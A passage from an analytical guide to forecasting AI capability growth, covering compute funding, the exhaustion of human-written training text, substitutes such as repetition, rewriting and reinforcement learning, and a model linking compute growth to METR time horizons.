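| All compute spending | $100 billion | $550 billion |
| Revenue needed | $170 billion | $910 billion |

The one-third share is a guess. If the system accounted for half of compute spending, the developer would need a third less revenue.

The date has to allow for lead time. With a lead time of two years, a developer must order most of a mid-2030 system by mid-2028, so investors will decide on the basis of revenue at that point. A company on course for $910 billion in mid-2030, with revenue doubling every year, would have about $230 billion in mid-2028. The forecaster can then write:

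*Spending on the largest training system grows 2.35-fold a year until 2028. It continues at that rate until 2030 if at least one developer has annualised revenue of $230 billion by mid-2028 and is still doubling it every year. Otherwise, spending stays at its 2028 level.*

You and Bye reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. To reach $230 billion in time, it would have to grow slightly less than twofold a year. OpenAI's revenue would have to grow about 2.6-fold a year from its reported level in November.

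Investors might accept less revenue. When Anthropic announced its $50 billion plan, the amount was more than five times its annualised revenue. At the same ratio, $140 billion of revenue would support a $770 billion system. But Anthropic's revenue had grown about ninefold in 2025, and lenders would probably not offer that ratio to a company growing slowly, so the condition includes a growth rate as well as an amount.

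The forecast of month-long software tasks by 2029 depends mainly on the first sentence of the condition. A model released in mid-2029 would train on systems that open in 2028 or early 2029, and developers must order most of them by early 2027. Given the contracts and loans of 2026, late construction threatens the 2029 date more than a shortage of money does.

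## Checking how long human-written text will last

A developer with enough chips, power and money still needs data to train on. Language models have mostly been trained on text that people put on the public web, and METR's 2029 date is based on the assumption that the supply will keep pace with demand. A forecaster can test this by estimating, in tokens, the stock of usable text and the amount that the largest training runs will need, then finding the year in which demand passes the stock.

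### Estimating the stock

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the amount of text in Google's index, which covers about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so the index contains roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they got a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that supplies most open training sets, holds about 130 trillion tokens.

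Much of this text does nothing to improve a model. Villalobos and colleagues concluded from experiments with filtered web text that 10% to 40% of the stock is usable once duplicates are removed. They then adjusted upward, because a model can train on the same text several times and keep improving, though less each time. They assumed that repetition multiplies the usable text by no more than five. If a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens is usable and repetition triples its value, the result is about 300 trillion, which is their central estimate of the effective stock. Their 90% interval runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

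Villalobos and colleagues expected the stock of web text to grow by only 0% to 10% a year, partly because the number of internet users is rising by just 2% to 4% a year. Hiring ten million people to type for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, but their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars. AI systems can produce text much faster, but the estimate excludes their output, and developers may also discard some of it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models, describes filtering out automatically generated web pages.

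### Projecting demand

Villalobos and colleagues projected the size of training sets in two ways. First, they extended the historical trend. The datasets of notable language models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2010, and the largest held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024. At that rate, the largest would reach 300 trillion tokens in just under four years. Second, they calculated the number of tokens from expected growth in compute. The two projections agree until about 2030, after which the second is lower because compute is expected to grow more slowly.

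Villalobos and colleagues combined the two and estimated that models will use the full stock between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval), most likely around 2028. By then the largest training run would use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. This assumes compute-optimal training, in which developers choose the model size and amount of text that give the best result for a given amount of compute.

In practice, developers often train a smaller model on more text than is compute-optimal, because smaller models cost less to run. Researchers call this overtraining. A model overtrained fivefold sees five times as many tokens per parameter, which takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much text for the same compute. If leading developers overtrained fivefold, they would use up the stock of human-written text by 2027. If they overtrained a hundredfold, they would have used it up by 2025. Meta overtrained Llama 3 70B about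 tenfold, but developers tend to overtrain their largest models less, because the wasted compute costs more.

### What changed after 2022

In 2022 the same group expected high-quality text to run out before 2026, though its later summary gives the date as 2024. It estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens because it assumed that roughly half of a good training set had to come from books, scientific papers and other curated sources. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text can train better models than curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold. Others showed that models can reuse text several times, which added a factor of two to five. Together these changes raise the estimate to between 100 and 250 trillion tokens, which accounts for most of the increase to the new central estimate.

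The 2022 paper's forecast of demand held up better than its forecast of supply. Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens in spring 2024, more than the whole stock of high-quality text as the 2022 paper had defined it. This was possible because developers had learned to use text that the paper excluded, not because people had written many times more text in two years. The paper had wrongly assumed that what counts as usable text would not change. The 2024 estimate also assumes the filtering and repetition methods of its time, so later findings could raise or lower it.

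### Adding images and video

Epoch AI's 2024 study of training in 2030, the source of the power and chip ranges above, also estimated that 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens of data would be available by then. The low end is close to the central estimate of 300 trillion for text alone, but the high end is more than 60 times that estimate.

Images and video account for much of the difference. Epoch AI estimated that the internet has about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Counting each image or second as 22 tokens adds roughly 400 trillion tokens, nearly as much as the raw text of the indexed web. To reach 20 quadrillion, several generous assumptions have to hold at once:

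| Step in the high-end case | Running total |
|---|---|
| Text on the indexed web, high estimate | 2 quadrillion |
| Add 40 trillion images and seconds of video, at 100 tokens each | 6 quadrillion |
| The stock doubles by 2030 | 12 quadrillion |
| Quality filters remove 80% | 2.4 quadrillion |
| Models train on the remainder 10 times | 24 quadrillion, or roughly 20 |

The number of tokens to count for each image is especially uncertain. Some models encode an image as 1,024 tokens and others as 32, and a less efficient encoding makes the stock of data look larger without adding any images. Epoch AI also cautioned that images and video may do little for a model's reasoning. Villalobos and colleagues, who counted about 30 tokens per image or second of video, concluded that existing images and video would not prevent a data shortage. For a forecast about software tasks, text alone is the safer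 starting point.

### Calculating how much text a run needs

The rule that training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens gives the demand for text once a forecaster chooses a ratio, r, of tokens to parameters. Since the number of parameters is tokens / r,

tokens = √(r × FLOP / 6)

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov argues that r may be about 240 for the largest models of the next few years. A run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would then need √(240 × 4 × 10²⁷ / 6) = 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens, or 400 trillion. The older ratio of 20 gives a much smaller number:

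| Tokens per active parameter | Run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 115 trillion | 410 trillion |
| 40 | 160 trillion | 580 trillion |
| 120 | 280 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| 240 | 400 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

Nesov projected these run sizes for 2026 and 2028. Both exceed the largest known training run, which Epoch AI listed in July 2026 as Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

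The ratio of 20 comes from Chinchilla, a 2022 model from DeepMind. Meta later found that about 40 was best for its own data at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B. Both are dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many newer models are sparse, meaning that they pass each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for instance, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion on each token. In each layer, a token passes through 6 of 384 experts chosen for it, plus one that every token uses.

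Sparse models get better results from the same compute, but they need more text to do so. Nesov cites experiments published in January 2025, in which compute-optimal training with one parameter in 8 active took about 3 times as many tokens per active parameter as it did for a dense model. With one in 32 active, it took about 6 times as many, which would raise Meta's 40 to 240 tokens per active parameter. A likely reason is that the FLOP count includes only the active parameters, while all the parameters have to be trained on the text. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro spreads its tokens evenly among its 384 experts, each expert processes only one token in 64.

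Nesov's ratio of 240 is an extrapolation that combines a measurement on one company's data with a multiplier from separate experiments, and no known training run is large enough to test it. If the ratio is wrong, the estimate of how much text is needed will be off by a smaller factor, because it grows with the square root of the ratio. A ratio 12 times as high requires only 3.5 times as much text.

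Developers' choices are weak evidence about the best ratio of training tokens to parameters, because developers also care about the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI counts 400 training tokens per active parameter for DeepSeek-V3 and 484 for Kimi K2. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022 among models whose parameters anyone can download. If compute also grows fourfold a year, the formula implies that training sets grow √(3.1 × 4) = 3.5-fold a year. That is close to the 3.7-fold growth that Epoch AI measured for language models, whereas a fixed ratio would give only twofold growth.

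### Training sets disclosed by late 2026

Few developers of the most capable models publish the size of their training sets, so the evidence comes mainly from open-weight models. Most of these figures are from *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a list last updated in February 2026:

| Model | Year | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
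| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 40 trillion | 2,350 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2025 | 36 trillion | 1,640 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 30.5 trillion | 950 |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 28.5 trillion | 710 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | 670 |

If the largest training sets had kept growing 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, they would hold nearly 150 trillion by late 2026. The 2026 models in the table were trained on far fewer tokens than that, and on slightly fewer than the largest 2025 training set. This could mean that good text is getting harder to find, but these developers also train with much less compute than the leaders. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took about 10²⁵ FLOP by the usual rule, a fiftieth of Grok 4's total. Epoch AI's dataset table does list OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 150 trillion tokens, but without a basis for the figure. It also lists Llama 4 Scout at 30 trillion instead of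 40.

These totals also include data other than human-written text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six fully open models, describes a pretraining mix with about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. About half of Kimi K2.5's total comes from a later stage that mixed text with images. The amount of text per token varies too. The 12.5 trillion tokens in *Motif 3* (2026) would be more than 15 trillion under the other tokenizers its developers compared, because their own tokenizer can put several words into one token.

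### What developers can get access to

AI developers may be unable to use some of the text on the public web. In 2024 Epoch AI noted that courts had not settled whether training on copyrighted text counts as fair use. It thought individual writers would seldom sue because they would struggle to prove that a model had trained on their work. Large publishers can afford to sue, but they can also sell licences, and OpenAI had already signed agreements with Stack Overflow, The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media. Epoch AI concluded that copyright was unlikely to reduce the total amount of usable text much but could remove a disproportionate share of the best text, such as books and news. A forecaster should check that conclusion against later court rulings and website restrictions.

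Outsiders can rarely tell from developers' own documents how much data a developer lost to restrictions or gained through licences. DeepSeek says that it pretrains on public internet data and on data licensed from third parties, but the V4 report names no specific datasets or licence sources, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. NVIDIA's page for the same model gives the amount of text only as more than 10 trillion tokens and lists the collection method as undisclosed.

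Tens of trillions of tokens are easy to get, but finding ten times as many is hard. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, described Essential-Web, an open dataset of 24 trillion tokens of web text labelled by subject and quality.

Private text is the largest unused source of training data. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens. Adding them to a high estimate for the indexed web would bring the raw stock to about 3 quadrillion and delay a shortage by about a year and a half. They doubted that developers would be able to use much of this text, because training on private messages would gravely violate users' privacy and invite lawsuits, much social media text is low quality, and rival companies each control part of the supply.

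### Reading an exhaustion date

A forecaster can rearrange the formula to find the largest training run that a given stock of text supports. The table also gives the date when a run would reach that size if compute grew fourfold a year from Llama 3.1 405B's level in mid-2024 and all of it went into pretraining on text.

| Effective stock | Limit at 20 tokens per parameter | Limit at 240 tokens per active parameter |
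|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, second half of 2027 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, late 2025 |
| 300 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, early 2029 | 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, spring 2027 |
| 1,000 trillion | 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, late 2030 | 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, early 2029 |

Uncertainty about the stock of human-written text moves the date it runs out by more than three years, and the choice of ratio moves it by almost two. A forecast that gives a single year shows neither effect.

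AI progress need not stop at such a date, though people often read it that way. A developer who runs out of new text can still enlarge the model, which shrinks the parameter term of the scaling law. If the parameter and data terms start out equal, enlarging the model can remove at most half of the error above E. With exponents of 0.3, halving that error in the ordinary way takes ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, and so 100 times the compute. Villalobos and colleagues got a similar result from their own model, in which the gains level off at the equivalent of about two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling. Getting close to that limit by enlarging the model alone would take far more than 100 times the compute, because the last gains require enormous models.

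A shortage would also arrive gradually. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* objected that scaling laws assume text of constant quality, whereas developers presumably use their best text first. Another replied that even unoriginal text helps a model learn rare things that appear only a few times in its training data. If both are right, each additional trillion tokens helps less than the last, well before the text runs out. Repetition, synthetic data and reinforcement learning could each ease the shortage further.

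Counting raw tokens as usable ones overstates the supply. Only about 50 to 200 trillion of the 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web are usable, so a training run that needs 400 trillion would have to go through them two to eight times. The effective stock of 300 trillion tokens already includes repetition, so multiplying it by five to allow for repetition counts it twice. Words and tokens are also easy to confuse. Epoch AI's 2024 study gives the size of the indexed web as 500 trillion words in its summary and 500 trillion tokens in its data section, although 500 trillion tokens is only about 400 trillion words.

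Fourfold growth would produce a training run of about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP by mid-2029, the date for month-long software tasks. If developers spent all of that compute on pretraining, they would need about 370 trillion tokens at the lower ratio and 1,300 trillion at the higher one. The first figure slightly exceeds the central estimate of the stock, and the second exceeds the top of its 90% interval. The 2029 date therefore depends on developers finding something other than new human-written text, unless the stock is larger than expected and the ratio stays near 20.

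## Judging what can replace new human-written text

A developer who runs short of new text can repeat the old text, have an AI model write more, train on practice tasks, or add images and video. To judge any of these methods, a forecaster needs to know how much new text it can replace. If compute grows fourfold a year and the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed, demand for text doubles every year. A method that does as much as doubling the supply of text would then postpone a shortage by one year, and one that does as much as quadrupling it would postpone the shortage by two.

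### Repeating text

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to measure the value of extra epochs, or full passes through the training text. In one set of experiments, they held compute fixed and reduced the amount of distinct text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens four times had a prediction error only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens once.

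They fitted this formula to the results:

effective tokens = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant of about 15. The first few repeats count almost in full, so four passes over the same text are worth 3.7 passes over fresh text. By the 16th pass, a token has 37% of its original value, and all 16 passes together are worth 10.5 fresh ones. The total cannot exceed 16 fresh passes, however many times the text is repeated.

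The formula doesn't account for the harm repetition can do. With enough repeats, a model overfits, which means it learns the quirks of its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore added a penalty to the scaling law. In its simplest form, the penalty is P · R · N/U, where N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. It grows with the size of the model, so a larger model can repeat the same text fewer times. They tested a more detailed version with 500 million tokens and a fixed compute budget. Muennighoff's formula gave 7 passes with 950 million parameters as the best use of that budget, and theirs gave 3 passes with 2.2 billion. The larger model predicted new text better.

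Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared each run on repeated text directly with runs on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after about

2.7 × (tokens per parameter)^0.24

passes, counting repeats as tokens. That is 5 or 6 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and 10 passes at 240. At those points the text has gone 3.3 and 5.5 times as far as in a single pass. For a sparse model the answer also depends on whether the relevant parameters are the active ones or all of them. If one parameter in 32 is active, 240 tokens per active parameter is only 7.5 per parameter overall, and the formula gives about 4 passes.

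The central estimate of 300 trillion tokens for the stock of human-written text already assumes that repeating the text in training triples its value. Raising that multiplier from 3 to 5.5 would delay the projected date when the stock runs out by about 10 months.

Chai and Xiong also found that a fixed amount of text limits how much compute is useful. With 500 million distinct tokens, their fitted model predicts the lowest error at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes over the text, and more compute than that increases the error. If the same proportions held, 100 trillion usable tokens would support training runs of up to about 10²⁹ FLOP, more than the 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP that fourfold growth implies for mid-2029. This extrapolates across five orders of magnitude in the amount of text, from models that each used one training recipe.

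### Spending more compute on the same text

Better training methods can get more out of each token. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how well a model could do with only 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. Their baseline was the usual approach, with the model size and the number of passes over the text tuned. They then raised weight decay, which keeps parameters small and so discourages overfitting, to as much as 30 times its usual value. This let a 1.4-billion-parameter model match what the usual approach would achieve with 2.1 times as much text.

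Next they trained several models separately and averaged their predictions (ensembling). Five models of that size did as well as the usual approach does with 3.75 times as much text. Kim and colleagues' headline figure of 5.17 times is an estimate for infinitely many, infinitely large models. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but they also trained a single small model on a mix of the original text and text that eight models had generated, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

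By the usual rule, the five-model ensemble took roughly 10,000 times as much compute as one compute-optimal pass over the same text. Scaling up in the same proportions to 100 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, more than 100 times the largest run that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030. Methods that use less compute provide part of the benefit. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay tenfold cut their overfitting penalty by about 70% without extra compute.

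Others have since reported larger gains at a similar scale. In qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), an ensemble totaling 18 billion parameters was trained on 100 million tokens and matched a standard model trained on a billion. Nobody has shown a tenfold gain on trillions of tokens, where developers can't afford to make models so large relative to the text, but Kim and colleagues' results up to 1.6 billion tokens suggest that the advantage persists as the amount of text grows.

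### Why synthetic data can make models worse

AI models can write far more text than people can, but training on that text can cause model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain of models, each trained on the output of the one before. Rare things disappear from the output first. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions an unusual disease, and a model generates 1,000 sentences for its successor. Even if the model has learned that frequency perfectly, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of its sentences mentions the disease. In that case, neither the successor nor any later model can learn about it.

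Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement for the whole dataset, and repeated the process for nine generations. Predictions got clearly worse when they kept none of the original articles, but only slightly worse when they kept a random 10% in each generation.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that replacing all earlier data is unrealistic, because the web accumulates text. They trained small language models on children's stories, with each model generating stories to train the next. Error rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old data, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old data. They also proved that, for a simple linear model, error grows without limit if each generation's data replace the last, but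 stays bounded if data accumulate. With accumulation, the nth generation adds error in proportion to 1/n², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65.

The dispute continued, partly over definitions. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) showed mathematically that mixing in even a small fixed share of synthetic data can keep a model from reaching the accuracy it would have with real data alone. But it compares datasets of the same total size, so every synthetic example displaces a real one, whereas a developer who has run out of real text has no more to use instead. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) traces much of the disagreement to whether researchers assume that new synthetic data is added to existing data or replaces it. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proved that certain kinds of models can collapse even when data accumulates.

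For a forecast to 2029, model collapse is a reason to doubt plans that rely on mostly synthetic text, but only a weak reason to expect AI progress to halt, since developers can keep training on the human-written text they already have.

### Rewritten text

Most large-scale synthetic data for pretraining now comes from models rewriting existing web pages, for example as encyclopedia entries or lists of questions and answers, so the facts still come from people. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) note in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* that Nvidia rewrote two trillion tokens this way for its Nemotron-CC dataset.

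For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models on different mixtures of natural and AI-written text. At larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewritten and two-thirds natural text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on natural text alone. Rewritten text alone was no faster than natural text, and AI-written textbooks alone were clearly worse. But the natural text was unfiltered, so some of the gain may come from cleaning up bad pages, which leading developers already do in other ways.

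Niklaus and colleagues used a stronger comparison. They generated more than a trillion tokens and trained models on an equal mix of rewritten and filtered web text. Rewriting pages as mathematical problems with worked solutions gave an average benchmark score of 15.3, against 13.8 for the best ordinary web dataset. A generator with 1 billion parameters did as well as one with 27 billion. A larger generator would have more knowledge to add, so the gain seems to come mostly from the format. Using the small generator also adds little compute, because generating a token with a 1-billion-parameter model takes less than 1% of the compute needed to train a 100-billion-parameter model on it.

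But rewriting the same page more times eventually stops helping. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) started from 200 million tokens of web text and found that the benefit levelled off at about 32 versions per page. At that point, the paper's best recipe for natural text would have needed 1.48 times as much text to match the result. Splitting each page into pieces and inserting AI-written reasoning between them raised this figure to 1.80. An outside model trained on trillions of tokens wrote the synthetic text, so part of the gain may be knowledge from text that the experiment did not count.

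It is unclear whether rewriting text still helps in large models. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that repeated and rewritten text both lose value sooner in larger models. Extrapolating from models of up to 600 million parameters, they predict that rewriting stops helping at 7 billion. *BeyondWeb* (2025), by the data company DatologyAI, reports that its rewritten text beat an earlier synthetic dataset by 2.6 percentage points at 8 billion parameters. This shows that better rewriting helps at that size, but it doesn't measure how much natural text the rewriting replaces. Qin and colleagues' method is also sensitive to small errors. They concluded that repeated tokens lose value as tokens per parameter rise, but Chai and Xiong, who measured the value directly in training runs, found the opposite.

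### How much time these methods buy

The table converts the measured gains into delays, assuming that demand for text doubles every year.

| Method | How much further text goes | Delay | Distinct text in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| High weight decay, one model | 2.1-fold | 13 months | 200 million tokens |
| High weight decay, five models | 3.75-fold | 23 months | 200 million tokens |
| Rewriting, 32 versions per page | 1.48-fold | 7 months | 200 million tokens |
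| Inserted reasoning, 32 per page | 1.80-fold | 10 months | 200 million tokens |

The comparison models also repeated their text, so these gains are in addition to those from ordinary repetition. Kim and colleagues found in 2026 that rewriting and ensembling still help when combined. If the ratio of tokens to parameters keeps rising as it has among open-weight models, demand grows 3.5-fold a year and the delays shrink by almost half.

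By Muennighoff's formula, four passes over 100 trillion usable tokens would be equivalent to the 370 trillion new tokens that the mid-2029 run needs at 20 tokens per parameter. At 240 tokens per active parameter, the run would need 1,300 trillion. Reaching that by repetition alone would take nearly twice the compute of training on new text. It would also take 25 passes, well past the 10 at which repeated tokens in Chai and Xiong's work have lost half their value. At the higher ratio, the developer would therefore need methods that have so far worked only on small amounts of text.

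### Practice tasks instead of text

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards doesn't need new human-written text because the model generates the text it trains on. The model attempts a task many times, a program checks each result, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. The checker might run tests on the model's code or compare a numerical answer with the known one. Training needs such a check to determine which attempts to reinforce.

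Tasks are now the scarce input. Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters and each attempt is a million tokens long. Generating an attempt and learning from it takes about 8 FLOP per parameter per token, or 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. With 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the total used to train Grok 4, a developer could run 1.25 billion attempts. At 100 attempts per task, the developer would need 12.5 million tasks with reliable checkers.

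The model also learns little from each attempt. In pretraining, it gets a correction for every token it predicts in a document, but a pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit of information, even when the attempt runs to a million tokens.

### Does the training create new abilities?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argued that this training mostly draws out abilities already present in the base model, the model before reinforcement learning. As evidence, researchers gave both models k tries at each task and counted the task as solved if any try succeeded. The trained model solves more tasks when k is small, but according to *Slowdown After 2028*, the base model overtakes it somewhere between 8 and 400 tries, depending on the benchmark.

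A small example shows how the two curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of two tasks. Training raises the chance to 90% on the first task but lowers it to zero on the second. With one attempt per task, the trained model solves 45% of tasks on average and the base model 5%. From 14 attempts on, the base model solves more, and with 100 it solves nearly all tasks while the trained model still solves only half.

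Nesov pointed out that the crossing point hardly moved with different versions of the algorithm or longer training, which suggests a lasting limit. In another experiment Nesov cites, training on 1,000 worked solutions raised models to a level comparable to that reached with reinforcement learning. A dataset that small could hardly have taught the underlying skills. But AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned board games by playing against itself, shows that reinforcement learning can create abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can do so in language models too if training follows a curriculum, a planned order of tasks.

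This dispute matters less than it seems to for the forecast of month-long tasks, because METR's time horizon depends on how often single attempts succeed. If training raises a base model's success rate on a task from one in a million to one in two, it has made the model useful for that task, even though it has only drawn out an existing ability. If training can only draw out existing abilities, that limit would matter for tasks the base model never completes, which may include month-long projects.

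### Ord's estimate of how poorly it scales

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, raised a different objection in October 2025, about cost. Using charts that OpenAI had published for its first reasoning models, he compared the gains from more reinforcement learning with the gains from letting the trained model think longer about each question. A tenfold increase in training gave about the same gain as a threefold increase in thinking. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase in training would match a 100-fold increase in thinking.

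Ord combined this with earlier estimates that 100 times more pretraining compute, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, has about the same effect as 1,000 times more thinking time. Matching that step with reinforcement learning alone would then take a million times (1,000²) as much reinforcement learning compute. Once reinforcement learning takes up much of developers' compute, it can grow only as fast as the total. If the total grows fourfold a year, each year's increase in reinforcement learning would have the same effect as doubling thinking time.

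The estimate rests on a few charts from one company. It also treats thinking time as a separate source of progress, although developers can train the next model on the best results of long thinking. Some of the gains that one model gets only by thinking longer can therefore become lasting abilities of the next.

### The record through 2026

Neither argument predicted the progress that followed in fields where answers can be checked. METR's time horizons have grown faster since 2023 and reached about 12 hours in early 2026. In mathematics, AI systems went from solving competition problems to proving long-open conjectures. A forecaster who concluded from the 2025 evidence that reasoning was near its ceiling would have been badly wrong.

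These gains don't refute the narrower claims, because developers also introduced better base models, used other models' solutions as training data, and let their systems think longer. To test the first claim, researchers would have to train the same base model for much longer and repeat the many-attempts comparison. To test Ord's claim, they would have to vary the amount of reinforcement learning while holding the base model and thinking time fixed.

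Much less is known about tasks that are hard to check, such as judging whether a research question is worth pursuing. Nesov found no public evidence in 2025 that the training generalises far beyond competition mathematics and coding. Progress in those two fields can't show whether the training works on hard-to-check tasks, because both fields have automatic checkers. METR's tasks are also scored automatically, so the trend toward month-long tasks is measured on work that suits this kind of training unusually well. The trend may overstate progress on software projects where the client's wishes are vague or faults appear only months later.

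### Images and video

The internet holds a lot of video, and Nesov expects developers to train on it if they have compute left over after using up the text. But a language model chooses each token from a list of perhaps 65,000, while the next frame of a video has far more possibilities, most of which differ only in irrelevant detail. The number of tokens in a video is therefore a poor guide to what a model can learn from it.

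Code has proved a good substitute for ordinary text in training. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code could double the effective amount of training data, even for tasks in ordinary language. A forecast that relies on video as training data for software tasks needs a similar measurement.

### A rule for auditing

A forecast that relies on a substitute for new text must say for which tasks, at what compute cost and on what evidence. "Synthetic data will solve the problem" meets none of these conditions. For month-long software tasks by 2029, an adequate entry might read:

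*Tasks: software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Substitutes: about four passes over existing text, some of it rewritten, plus reinforcement learning on millions of practice tasks. Cost: under 10% more pretraining compute than with fresh text if 20 tokens per parameter is enough, and about twice as much at 240; reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the total. Evidence: good for a few passes over text, limited to small models for rewriting, and indirect for reinforcement learning, because the gains through 2026 had several causes.*

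## Recalculating a forecast when compute growth slows

If a shortage of power, chips or money slows compute growth around the end of the decade, forecasters need a rule for how much to delay their predicted dates. Whitfill and colleagues proposed one in November 2025, and readers can check each step of the calculation behind their forecast that AI will be able to complete month-long software tasks in 2033.

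### From compute to time horizons

Let Y be the time horizon, C the compute used for training, E the compute used for experiments, and A the gain from algorithmic progress. A × C is then effective compute, and the model starts by assuming that the horizon depends on nothing else:

Y = F(A × C)

The growth rates below are logarithms, so fourfold growth a year counts as ln 4 = 1.39 and twofold growth as half of that. Multiplying two quantities adds their growth rates, which gives

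growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

The next step explains where algorithmic progress comes from. Whitfill and colleagues borrow a standard equation from the economics of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments speed up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If A grows more slowly than the pace that keeps this ratio constant, the ratio rises and A's growth speeds up. The reverse happens if A grows faster. So when experimental compute E grows steadily, A settles at that pace, which is λ/β times the growth rate of E.

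Suppose also that training and experiments keep fixed shares of a developer's research compute. Both then grow at the same rate, and

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In this model, that is possible only if ε was also constant. If ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of horizons.

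Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.45 and take λ/β ≈ 0.95 from earlier work on OpenAI. With these values, horizons should grow about 0.9 times as fast as compute (0.45 × 1.95). This roughly fits OpenAI's record, where horizons and compute grew at nearly the same rate.

The equation for A leaves out researchers, whether human or AI. When Whitfill and colleagues included human staff, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers could change the result much more, because their number can grow far faster than a company's human staff.

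### Testing the model on Llama and Qwen

If ε is constant, models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line on a log-log plot of horizon against compute. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which each come in several sizes. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. They also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, but with less care than METR usually takes.

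After each combination of model family and benchmark got its own starting level, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points (R² = 0.906). But the largest models fell below the line, possibly because Meta trained all the Llama sizes on the same text, so the largest had the least text per parameter. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same prediction error, R² rose to 0.949.

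Two families are a small sample, and a curve that bends downward fits even better than the straight line, at 0.972, though it has an extra parameter. Slower compute growth delays the forecast date for week-long tasks by two years with the straight line and by seven years with the curve.

The slope is uncertain as well. Combined with METR's data, it implies that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. The model also assumes that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, which the test cannot check because it compares AI models that share the same algorithms.

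### The forecast under OpenAI's spending plans

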